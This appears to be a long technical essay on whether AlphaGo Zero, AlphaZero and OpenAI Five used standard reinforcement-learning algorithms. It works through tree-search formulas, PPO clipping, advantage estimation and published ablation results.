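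In the last year, environment design has become a business. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments in which models practice using a web browser or Excel. He doubts that this leads to general ability, since people do not need to rehearse every program they might use. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which has a commercial interest in RL, sees environment building as the main work. AI Engineer's (2026) summary of his conference talk explains that, besides choosing an algorithm, someone has to construct the tasks, the simulated worlds and the scoring to train an agent. Both accounts support Brooks's claim that the human effort has moved.

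### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "algorithm". If it means only the learning rule, OpenAI Five used an existing one and IMPALA added a correction to an existing one. AlphaGo Zero is harder to classify even on this narrow definition, because its network learns to imitate the results of the search, so any statement of its learning rule has to describe the search too.

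If "algorithm" also includes the search, the architecture, the interface and the training machinery, none of the three teams used a standard one. But this definition may be too broad to be useful, because hardly any system would count as standard under it. Marcus observed that humans make choices about the layers, units and learning rate of every neural network.

The sides also differ on how quickly a method becomes standard. A method can count as standard because it is old, or because people other than its inventors already use it unchanged. PPO was too new in mid-2018 to meet the first test, but it did well on the second. The winning entries in OpenAI's Retro Contest that year, in which outsiders trained agents to play video games, were tuned versions of PPO and of a Q-learning method called Rainbow. V-trace and AlphaGo Zero's training loop were new when DeepMind published them and only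 became standard afterwards. People who call all three systems standard today may be describing what the methods later became.

Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which had learned by RL decades earlier. But he added that there was "an additional innovation in how the search was done".

Whether a part that only speeds up learning is essential depends on how much compute is available. Marcus predicted that a Go program without convolution, or something that does similar work, would not play as well after a comparable amount of training. Sutton's essay is about what happens as compute keeps growing, so they can both be right. Making learning ten times faster is equivalent to about 3.3 doublings of compute. The largest training runs would grow by that much in about 11 months at the pace of OpenAI's 2018 chart,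 or in six to seven years at the pace of Moore's law. Matching a thousandfold speedup would take just under three years at the first pace and about 20 years at the second. Convolution may well have been indispensable to a team in 2017 even if growing compute makes it replaceable in the long run.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the claim covers only the final training run or the whole project. A final run can look simple, with one learning rule and a lot of hardware, because the team has already discarded everything that failed. Marcus complained that machine-learning researchers try many architectures and settings but publish few of them, so readers cannot tell how much searching went into a success. Brooks's total cost would include all of that searching. The final run matters most to someone repeating the result, who can copy the settings that worked, but an estimate of the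 work needed to master a new game must also include the search for settings. For OpenAI Five, the final run is hard to separate from the search, because the team kept changing the agent during its ten months of training.

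## Was AlphaGo Zero's method new, and what did each part contribute?

AlphaGo Zero trains its network to imitate a search that the network itself guides. Anything new in the method should be in this loop, which is short enough to follow by hand.

### One turn of the loop

The network takes a Go position as 17 grids of 19×19 points. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight mark the opponent's stones in the same positions, and the last shows whose turn it is. The network returns 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for passing, and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's outcome for the player to move. Silver and colleagues call a move's probability its *prior* because it comes before any look-ahead.

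The program then builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree it stores the prior P, the number of visits N, and Q, the average of the estimates v that it has collected behind that move. Every simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates N and Q for every move on the path that led there.

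Suppose c = 1 and the program has run 16 simulations from a position with three candidate moves, so that √(ΣN) = 4:

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 × 4 / 11 = 0.073 | 0.573 |
| Side | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 × 4 / 6 = 0.333 | 0.733 |
| Centre | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 4 / 2 = 0.600 | 0.600 |

The next simulation explores the side move, although the corner move has a better average. If the new position gets an estimate of −0.2, the side move's average falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and its score falls to 0.595. The centre move's score is now 0.618, so the following simulation would explore the centre move.

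If the search stops after 17 simulations, the three moves have 10, 6 and 1 visits. The training target is each move's share of the visits, or 59%, 35% and 6%. The priors were 20%, 50% and 30%, so the search has shifted most of the weight to the corner. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, the program picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, it always plays the move with the most visits.

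When the game ends, each position in it gets a label z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then lowers this loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + 0.0001 × ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network estimated v = 0.4 and the player won, this term would be 0.6² = 0.36. The middle term, the *cross-entropy*, compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's target π. In the example it is 1.26, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.85 if p matched π exactly. The last term, *weight decay*, pulls the network's parameters θ towards zero, which makes the network less likely to memorize its training games.

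Each training batch of 2,048 positions comes from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far, and starts generating the new games in its place only if it wins more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass this test by chance about one time in 50.

At first the network's estimates are random, and the only real information comes from finished games, which the program scores by the rules. The network can learn to judge late positions first, because they are closest to a known result. The search can then use those judgments to find better moves slightly earlier, and so on back to the opening.

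Earlier versions of AlphaGo also used search, but mainly to play matches. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 learned to imitate human moves, then improved its policy with the kind of policy-gradient method described for the corridor. That method learns from a single result per game, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search gives the network a separate target for every position, so the network also learns which moves were good in games it lost.

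AlphaGo Zero's method developed gradually. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Lee's value network already learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, and that they repeated this process several times. They call it an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero's method.

### Where the parts came from

The overall scheme, *policy iteration*, is much older than deep learning. Silver and colleagues trace it to a 1960 book by Ronald Howard. It alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and changing the policy to prefer actions with higher value. It solves the three-square corridor in one round. Under the coin-flipping policy, stepping right is worth more than stepping left in every square (in A, 0.9 × 0.524 = 0.472 against 0.9 × 0.429 = 0.386), so the improved policy always steps right, which is the best possible. Go has far too many positions to do this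 exactly, so AlphaGo Zero approximates both steps. The search improves the policy, the outcomes of self-play games evaluate it, and the network stores the results of both steps.

Learning a value function from self-play also has a long history. Silver and colleagues trace *temporal-difference learning*, which trains an estimate towards a later estimate, back to a checkers program. Tesauro's TD-Gammon used it to reach master level at backgammon in 1994. Similar programs did well at chess, Othello and Scrabble, but relied on input features or feature templates that people had designed. In Go, self-play programs before AlphaGo, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only weak amateur level.

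AlphaGo Zero's search method came from earlier work on Go. Earlier programs had estimated a position by playing many random games from it to the end and averaging the results. In 2006, Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* combined these random games with a growing search tree. His program Crazy Stone won the gold medal for Go on the small 9×9 board at that year's Computer Olympiad.

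In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári published UCT, a rule for choosing which branch to explore. Coulom's slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, give the formula behind it as W/N + c√(log t / N), where W is a move's wins, N is its random games and t is the random games of all moves together. As the number of random games grows, the average results provably converge to the value under best play by both sides. The only Go knowledge Coulom lists in Crazy Stone is a ban on filling in one's own *eyes*, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive.

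MCTS greatly improved computer Go. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013) wrote in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* that the gap between programs and the best human players had narrowed very significantly, but that programs were still far weaker.

UCT's bonus depends only on visit counts and is infinite for a move with no visits, so the search tries every legal move once before it repeats any. At the start of a Go game, that takes 361 simulations at the first level of the tree alone. AlphaGo Zero's formula is a variant of PUCT, which Silver and colleagues credit to a 2011 paper by Christopher Rosin. Its prior lets the search skip moves that look hopeless. With c = 1, a move with a prior of 0.1% has a bonus of only 0.04 even after 1,600 simulations, so the search may never try it.

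This saves a lot of computation, but it can make the program keep overlooking a good move. If the move's prior is tiny, the search never visits it, so its training target is zero and its prior stays tiny. To give every move a chance of being tried, DeepMind mixed random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of 25%.

The selection formula was not new in 2017 either. Silver and colleagues describe the selection step as almost identical to the one in the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo Zero's search was simpler than before because it relied on the network's estimate alone, without also playing random games to the end.

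Earlier researchers had also trained policies to copy a search. A 2003 method by Lagoudakis and Parr tried each action many times with random continuations, then trained a policy to choose the action that did best. Silver and colleagues call it a precursor of their policy training. A later method of the same kind set the record at Tetris, although it used simple continuations and hand-made features. In 2014, Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to copy the moves of MCTS in Atari games. Their network did not guide the search, so the search stayed the same and the network could only approach its level.

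### A second team with the same idea

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) also trained a neural network to imitate a tree search, then used the network to guide further searches. They called the method Expert Iteration, with the tree search as the "expert" and the network as its "apprentice". They tested it on 9×9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

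AlphaGo Zero and the algorithm of Anthony and colleagues share the main features, including a network with policy and value outputs and training targets made of visit shares. Anthony and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an independently developed version of their algorithm. They published their version with a policy network after DeepMind had submitted its paper to *Nature* but before *Nature* printed it. They developed the value network before the *Nature* paper appeared but published it afterwards, so neither team could have copied the complete method from the other's publications.

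Anthony and colleagues estimated that DeepMind used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as they did. Their Hex program kept some older tools, such as random games played to the end, and it started by imitating plain MCTS to save time. It added no noise at the current position, because its formula kept UCT's guarantee that every move gets at least one visit. It also had no 55% test, because they found such tests unnecessary and too computationally demanding for their short training runs.

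The Expert Iteration experiments are more informative than DeepMind's about the training loop, because they compared it with an older learning rule. Starting from the same network, the researchers continued training with either Expert Iteration or REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method of the kind that had improved AlphaGo's policy in 2015. For the same number of network evaluations, Expert Iteration learned faster and produced stronger policies. It also improved steadily, which the researchers explained by noting that a search considers several replies to each move, so its plans don't overfit to a single opponent. This might also be why AlphaGo Zero avoided the oscillations that earlier work had led people to expect from self-play.

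The comparison used a small game and networks that had already learned from MCTS. It also doesn't show whether REINFORCE would have caught up with far more computation, as defenders of "old algorithms plus compute" would claim. But with equal computation, the new loop did better than REINFORCE in the one direct test available in 2017.

The same team found that MCTS with a policy network won 97% of its games against plain MCTS, although evaluating the network halved the search speed. Doubling the number of simulations of plain MCTS raised its win rate only to 56%.

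On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into rating points, the 97% win rate from adding the network corresponds to a gain of about 600 points, and the 56% from doubling the simulations to about 42. If every doubling kept adding 42 points, plain MCTS would need some 14 doublings, or about 16,000 times as many simulations, to match the gain from the network.

The final Hex program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion with a hand-made theorem prover, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. A newer MoHex, about 250 points stronger on a larger board, was not available for a match. So the loop worked well with a small fraction of DeepMind's computing power, but this does not show that it would have been enough for Go.

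### Was the search a known method in disguise?

Three years later, Grill, Altché and colleagues at DeepMind and Columbia University found that AlphaGo Zero's search is closer to ordinary policy-gradient methods than it looks. Their paper, *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), starts from methods that improve a policy in small, controlled steps. Each step gives more probability to high-value actions, with a penalty for moving too far from the old policy. The paper places PPO, the learning rule of OpenAI Five, in the same family.

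They proved that the visit shares in AlphaGo Zero's search approximately solve a problem of this kind. The old policy is the network's priors, the values are the averages Q, and the penalty weakens as the number of simulations grows. So with little search the result stays near the priors, and with more search it depends increasingly on Q.

In the worked example, the exact solution of the optimization problem gives the corner move 39%, the side 51% and the centre 10%. The visit shares are 58%, 32% and 11% (the proof adds one visit to each move to avoid dividing by zero). The formula selects the side move, the only one below its ideal share, so each new simulation brings the visit shares closer to the exact solution.

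DeepMind did more than rediscover an existing method. Grill and colleagues stress that DeepMind crafted the formula by hand, independently of this line of research. The theory also explains only how the search uses the values Q, which come from looking ahead with a perfect copy of the game's rules. PPO never looks ahead, so its similarity to AlphaGo Zero leaves out the part of AlphaGo Zero that takes the most computation.

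The theory suggested replacing the visit shares with the exact solution, and Grill and colleagues tested this on a scaled-down version of MuZero. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the new version did much better than the original with only 5 simulations per move, but the two scored about the same with 24 or more.

Ms. Pac-Man has at most 18 actions, so 24 simulations are little more than one per action. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for at most 362 moves, or more than four per move. If this ratio is what matters, AlphaGo Zero searched enough to make up for the weakness of its hand-made formula. This is only a plausible guess, because Grill and colleagues did not test Go.

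### What the ablations measured

DeepMind published ratings for several players that had five seconds to think about each move:

| Player | Elo rating | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | New loop, residual network, no human games |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Same algorithm and network design, plus human games, hand-made features and random playouts |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Separate convolutional networks, human games |
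| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Earlier version of AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | Plays the move with the highest prior, no search |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan with search. Adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games, and a gap of 600 points about 97%.

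Silver and colleagues also tested the network's design. AlphaGo Lee used a plain convolutional network, while AlphaGo Zero used a *residual* one, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Each block then only has to learn a correction, and the training signal can reach the earliest layers through the additions, so very deep networks can be trained. Kaiming He and colleagues had introduced this design for image recognition. Tristan Cazenave applied a variant to Go at about the same time as DeepMind, but he trained it only on human games, and it reached the level of a strong amateur.

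DeepMind trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. Two networks had the plain design and two had the residual design. Within each pair, one network combined policy and value in a shared body, and the other kept them separate, as AlphaGo Lee had done. Each network then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value added around another 600.

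The plain networks had 12 convolutional layers in each body and the residual ones had 39, so the comparison changed depth as well as wiring. In a stack of 3×3 filters, information moves one point per layer, and 12 layers are not enough to carry it across a board 19 points wide. Some of the 600-Elo gain may come from the larger network, which is a form of compute. The residual wiring made it possible to train this larger network, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

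Combining policy and value lets the program run one network per position instead of two, so it can fit more simulations into five seconds. Silver and colleagues thought the more important benefit was that the network has to learn a representation useful for both tasks. They did not test the two explanations separately, for example by giving every player the same number of simulations.

The gains of 600 points for the residual design, 600 for the shared network and 2,130 for the search should not be added together, because they come from different experiments. The design tests used networks of the three-day size, with the search switched on in every case. The 2,130 points are the difference between the larger network of the 40-day run with the search and the same network without it.

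The parts also depend on each other. The combined network predicted human moves slightly less accurately than the separate ones and gained its strength from better value estimates. Without search, a player picks the move with the highest prior and ignores the value estimate. So combining the networks, which added 600 points with search, might have added nothing without it.

Most importantly, every network in these tests, including the plain ones, learned from games that the complete AlphaGo Zero had played. If the plain networks had needed to generate their own games, those games would have been weaker at first, and the networks' disadvantage could have grown from one round to the next or shrunk with enough training. The paper includes no run of the full loop with AlphaGo Lee's network, which would have measured this effect.

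The same problem affects the search. Switching it off for a match shows how much it adds to a finished network, but that network had learned its moves from the search. Without search during training, there would have been no visit shares to imitate, and DeepMind would have needed a different learning rule. The 2,130 points don't measure how well a program trained without search would have played.

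Adding these numbers together can give absurd results. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Subtracting 1,200 for the network design would leave about 250 points for the new training loop, the larger network and 40 days of self-play combined. That can't be right, because the weaker designs were also given what that loop produced.

AlphaGo Master gives a better idea of what the loop and network design achieved together. Master kept the human games, hand-made features and random playouts of AlphaGo Lee, but used the new algorithm and network. It was rated 1,119 Elo points higher than AlphaGo Lee while running on 4 of Google's chips instead of 48. Dropping all three then added another 327 points. This fits Silver and Hassabis's claim that the change of algorithm mattered most, but the algorithm and the network changed at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their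 effects.

In one experiment, DeepMind kept the network design the same but trained it to predict human players' moves from an online archive. This network predicted 54.3% of professional moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. Yet the self-taught player was stronger within the first 24 hours. So training the residual design on plenty of human data was not enough to produce AlphaGo Zero's strength, and the self-play loop added something that imitating humans did not.

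Results in chess are further evidence that the parts work best together. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, their paper on AlphaGo Zero's successor, that chess programs using traditional MCTS had been much weaker than those using *alpha-beta* search, the standard method, which assumes best play by both sides and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Programs that combined alpha-beta search with a neural network had also failed to compete, because the networks were too slow. The successor, which combined MCTS with a neural network, beat the best conventional program.

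Silver and colleagues suggest that a neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out in MCTS, which averages over many positions, whereas alpha-beta search passes the largest errors straight up the tree. This conjecture would explain why either the neural network or MCTS would have looked like a poor choice if tested alone in chess.

### What DeepMind built in, and what AlphaZero dropped

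Marcus objected that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate because its designers had supplied it with knowledge. Silver and colleagues published a list of what they had supplied, beginning with perfect knowledge of the rules, which determine the legal moves, the position after each move, and the winner. The rules amount to a perfect simulator, and a program that had to discover them for itself could not run a search like AlphaGo Zero's.

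AlphaGo Zero trained with slightly different rules from those used in its matches. Human scoring depends on the players agreeing about which stones are dead, and it is not well defined if a game stops early. The program therefore trained with the Tromp–Taylor rules, a formal version that a computer can apply to any position, while DeepMind scored the matches by Chinese rules. Games that reached 722 moves ended automatically.

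The designers also matched the network's input to the grid of the board. They included earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, so the current stones alone don't determine which moves are legal. The colour to play matters because White gets extra points, called *komi*, for moving second.

Finally, DeepMind used the board's symmetry. It trained the network on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, and the search evaluated each new position in a randomly chosen orientation, which averages out some of the network's errors.

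AlphaGo Zero had no rule against filling in its own eyes, so it had to learn to avoid this. According to Silver and colleagues, every previous Go program had needed such a rule, including Crazy Stone, which had little other knowledge of the game.

Choosing the settings also took some human effort and computation. DeepMind chose the search parameters with an automatic tuning method, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again with the three-day network before starting the 40-day run. The three days of training therefore don't include all the effort and computation that went into the three-day program.

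AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, removed several of these aids in order to play chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go:

| Feature | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as a perfect simulator | Yes | Yes |
| Grid-shaped input with eight positions of history | Yes | Yes |
| Use of rotations and reflections | Yes | No |
| 55% test before a new network takes over | Yes | No, always uses the latest network |
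| Search settings tuned for the game | Yes | No, apart from the amount of noise |
| Possible results | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss |
| Simulations per move in training | 1,600 | 800 |

In Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points, so the symmetries, the 55% test and the special tuning were not essential to reaching that level. But AlphaZero also had more training. It played 21 million games instead of 4.9 million, with half as many simulations per move, so it did about twice as much search in total. It also trained on twice as many positions.

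The extra compute may have replaced the knowledge that DeepMind removed. This fits Sutton's view that knowledge mostly gives a head start, but the match did not separate the effect of adding compute from the effect of removing knowledge. DeepMind also did not repeat the 40-day run, so AlphaZero never had to equal the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero.

Chess was a harder test of whether the method worked beyond Go. Convolution suits chess less well, because a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the whole board. But AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program, after four hours of training on a cluster that used 5,000 of Google's chips to produce games. It won 28 games and drew 72 in their first match.

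Critics objected to the match conditions, and AlphaZero may have had better hardware. DeepMind later published the results of a longer, 1,000-game match against several versions of Stockfish, with settings from a championship final. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page.

AlphaZero still received tailored inputs. For chess, its network took 119 grids, including separate ones for each type of piece, for castling rights and for draws by repetition. It output moves as 73 grids, one for each way a piece can travel from a square. DeepMind reported that a plain list of moves worked almost as well and trained slightly slower, so the grid format for moves apparently mattered little. The simulator and the search remained through all of these simplifications.

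### Was the combination standard in 2017?

Almost every part of AlphaGo Zero was familiar when it appeared. Policy iteration was more than fifty years old, MCTS was eleven, and residual networks were established in image recognition. DeepMind had already used a network to guide a Go search in 2015. On this evidence, someone could fairly call AlphaGo Zero a combination of existing ideas.

But the combination itself was not standard. Before 2017, nobody seems to have published a method in which a neural network and a tree search repeatedly improved each other, starting from random play. Two teams then did so independently within months of each other. This suggests that the idea was a natural next step for people who knew the earlier work, but neither team could take the method from a library or textbook and scale it up.

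Judged by its age and outside use, AlphaGo Zero's method became standard only later, when teams outside DeepMind rebuilt it in programs such as ELF OpenGo and KataGo.

The term "policy iteration" covers so much of RL, including AlphaGo Zero's predecessors, that applying it to AlphaGo Zero does not settle whether the method was new. The narrower claim that a standard learning rule was responsible for AlphaGo Zero's results is wrong, because DeepMind replaced the policy gradient rule it had used on the earlier AlphaGo.

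Compute was still important. The Hex program ran the same loop on far less hardware, but only on a much smaller problem. AlphaGo Zero's developers had found a way to turn more search into better training data, which the 2015 policy gradient did not do. DeepMind did not report an experiment that used the older rule with the same number of chips.

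## Did OpenAI Five use an unmodified algorithm?

OpenAI used one learning rule, PPO, throughout OpenAI Five's training, whereas DeepMind changed its rule between the first AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI did change the network, the inputs, the hardware and the game. If "algorithm" means only the learning rule, OpenAI Five therefore came close to using an unmodified one. But PPO is harder to define than its one-line formula suggests, and OpenAI ran it without the feature its inventors had emphasized most.

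### The clipped objective

A policy-gradient method normally uses each batch of experience for one update and then discards it. The batch records how actions turned out under the policy that collected it, so it goes out of date as the policy changes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to learn from each batch several times. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, they reported that repeating the ordinary update on the same data often ruins the policy by changing it too much.

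PPO keeps track of how far the policy has moved. For each action in the batch, it divides the action's probability under the updated policy by its probability when the agent took it, which gives a ratio r. It then maximizes the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

A is the estimated advantage of the action, and "clip" limits r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

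In square B of the corridor, the coin-flipping agent steps right half the time, and a right step has an advantage of 0.138. The table gives the value of PPO's objective for that step after updates of different sizes:

| New chance of stepping right | r | r × A | Clipped r × A | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 1.0 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
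| 70% | 1.4 | 0.193 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.110 | 0.083 |

Raising the action's chance from 50% to 60% improves the objective, but raising it further to 70% adds nothing, so this step stops pushing the chance up. If other data have lowered the chance to 30%, the objective uses the unclipped value, and this step still pushes the chance back up. Clipping removes the push only when the change already looks like a large improvement.

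The full objective has two more terms, and OpenAI Five used both. One trains the critic, and the other is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for being unpredictable so that the agent keeps exploring. In short tests, Berner and colleagues found that their default bonus weight of 0.01 worked best, although an agent trained without the bonus still learned.

*PPO* is also the name of a family of algorithms. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that PPO can use any objective of this general type, and that the clipped objective is the most common. OpenAI Five used the clipped objective, with the value of ε that had done best in the original tests.

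PPO's results in those tests were good but not overwhelming. On seven simulated robots, clipped PPO averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, while the same method without clipping scored −0.39. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30 games, but by the end of training an earlier method called ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

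"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" stresses that PPO is simple and works with many kinds of network. Its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), sets a hard limit on how much each update may change the policy, but does not work if the policy and the critic share parameters. OpenAI Five's policy and critic shared a recurrent core with 84% of the network's parameters, so it could not have used TRPO in its usual form. This is a stronger reason for choosing PPO than the fact that it was the first method to make progress on Dota 2, because another method might have caught up with the same tuning and hardware.

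### Estimating the advantage

The formula needs a value for A, which the agent cannot observe directly. OpenAI Five estimated A with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed this method in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), two years before PPO. They credited the GAE formula to papers from 1998 and 2009, so this part of OpenAI Five was not new.

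GAE starts from the critic's prediction error at each step:

δ = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

The error is positive if things went better than the critic had predicted. GAE then adds up the errors from the current step onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

A = δ₀ + (γλ) δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the critic. Suppose the corridor agent starts in A and happens to step right three times, with γ = 0.9. If the critic is accurate, the three errors are 0.043, 0.138 and 0.264. If the critic is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere, they are 0, 0 and 1. The estimated advantage of the first step is then:

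| Critic | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.043 | 0.354 | 0.381 |
| Untrained | 0 | 0.731 | 0.810 |

The true advantage of stepping right from A is 0.043, which is what the accurate critic gives with λ = 0. With λ = 1, the first step also gets credit for the two lucky coin flips after it, so the estimate is about nine times too high in this episode. Over many episodes, such errors cancel out. With an untrained critic, λ = 0 is useless because the first step gets no credit for an exit two steps later. Higher values of λ make the estimates noisier but less sensitive to a bad critic.

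OpenAI Five used λ = 0.95. With γ = 0.9993, the weight on later errors halves about every 13 decisions, or 1.8 seconds of play, so events minutes later can affect the estimate almost entirely through the critic's predictions.

Berner and colleagues tested whether planning further ahead, with a γ closer to 1, helped. They defined the *horizon* as the time between decisions divided by 1 − γ, which is about three minutes at γ = 0.9993. They took a skilled agent trained with this horizon and continued its training with several others. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), with diminishing returns. They did not test beginner agents, because they expected only skilled agents to plan long-term.

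This supports OpenAI's claim that existing methods could handle long games without hierarchy, at least once an agent plays well. Changing the discount factor γ does not change the algorithm, though someone had to discover that such extreme values would work.

### The details that the formula leaves out

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined OpenAI's public PPO code and found nine additions to the published formula that the PPO paper either omitted or barely mentioned. For example, the code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, lowers the learning rate during training, limits the size of gradients and starts the network's weights in a special pattern. Engstrom and colleagues called these additions *code-level optimizations*.

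They then compared PPO and TRPO with and without the additions on three simulated bodies that learn to move. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping, best mix of additions | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
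| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The additions raised PPO's score by 17 to 20% on all three tasks. Without them, PPO was slightly worse than TRPO on Walker2d and 5 to 15% better on the other two. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the additions accounted for most of PPO's lead over TRPO. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat PPO by a wide margin.

PPO without clipping did better than the bare version of PPO on all three tasks, which seems to contradict the 2017 test, where removing clipping was disastrous. One likely reason is that Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version. They searched for its best mix of additions, and its best learning rates were five to eight times smaller than PPO's. Small steps may keep the policy close to its old version without clipping.

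Clipping is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each round of updates, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping, and its size depends on the learning rate and the data. Engstrom and colleagues measured the ratios during training and found that the largest consistently exceeded the limit.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google (2020) ran a larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, which tested more than 50 such design choices by training over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. They noted that papers rarely discuss these choices at length, which makes it hard to attribute progress to any particular algorithm.

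OpenAI Five used versions of at least three of the nine additions. It scaled rewards by a running estimate of their spread, lowered its learning rate during training, and limited each parameter's gradient according to that gradient's recent size. OpenAI's public code instead limits the combined size of all the gradients.

These experiments used tiny networks, with two layers of 64 units for the policy, so the result may not apply to a network with 159 million parameters. Berner and colleagues did not report a run of OpenAI Five without clipping. If the result does carry over, there is less reason to call OpenAI Five's algorithm unmodified but more reason to call it old, because the credit would shift from PPO's new formula to the much older actor-critic method, run with careful settings.

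### Running PPO on thousands of machines

PPO as published in 2017 alternates between collecting data and optimizing the policy, and the two phases do not overlap. A set of actors plays with a fixed policy for a while, then the optimizer makes several passes over the data, and the actors switch to the new policy.

OpenAI's Rapid system played games and updated the network at the same time. Between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores ran the games, one pool of graphics chips chose the actions, and a second pool of 480 to 1,536 chips computed the updates. This second pool drew samples at random from a buffer that the games kept refilling, and it published a new version of the network after every 32 updates. At the peak, a single update used 2.9 million decision points, while Engstrom and colleagues' agents collected 2,048 for a whole round of updates.

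To see what mattered at this scale, Berner and colleagues ran small experiments with a batch one-eighth the size of the one they later used for a full run. Each experiment lasted about a week, and they ran most settings only once. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a player with a lead of about 8.3 points wins roughly 80% of games. A hand-written bot scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. The experiments compared how quickly agents reached ratings of up to 175, so they provide little evidence about the later stages of training.

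Asynchronous training was clearly worthwhile because it saved time. In a run that waited for fresh data and used each sample at most once, the agent learned about as much per update as in the normal setup but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150.

This speeds up training, but some of the data comes from an outdated policy. Berner and colleagues measure this *staleness* as the number of versions between the network that played and the one being trained. Early in the project, the machines played complete games before sending data to the optimizers, so the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old. The resulting gradients were often useless or destructive. OpenAI then had the machines send data after every 256 decisions, about 34 seconds of play, which kept staleness between 0 and 1.

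To measure the effect of stale data, the team held data in a queue before training on it. A delay of about eight model versions, only a few minutes in a run that lasts months, slowed learning markedly. In June 2018, gwern had already suspected that OpenAI Five suffered from stale data and would benefit from a correction for it. OpenAI shortened the delay and kept the same learning rule, whereas DeepMind changed IMPALA's learning rule to correct for such delays. Berner and colleagues suggested that methods more tolerant of old data might be worth investigating.

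Reusing data was just as harmful. The team reduced the number of machines playing games but left the optimizers unchanged, so each sample was used in more updates. Using each sample two or three times slowed learning by about half. In the most extreme run, which averaged 6.3 uses per sample, the agent never reached a rating of 75, which is well below the hand-written bot's. Fewer machines also meant less varied games, so reuse may not be the whole cause.

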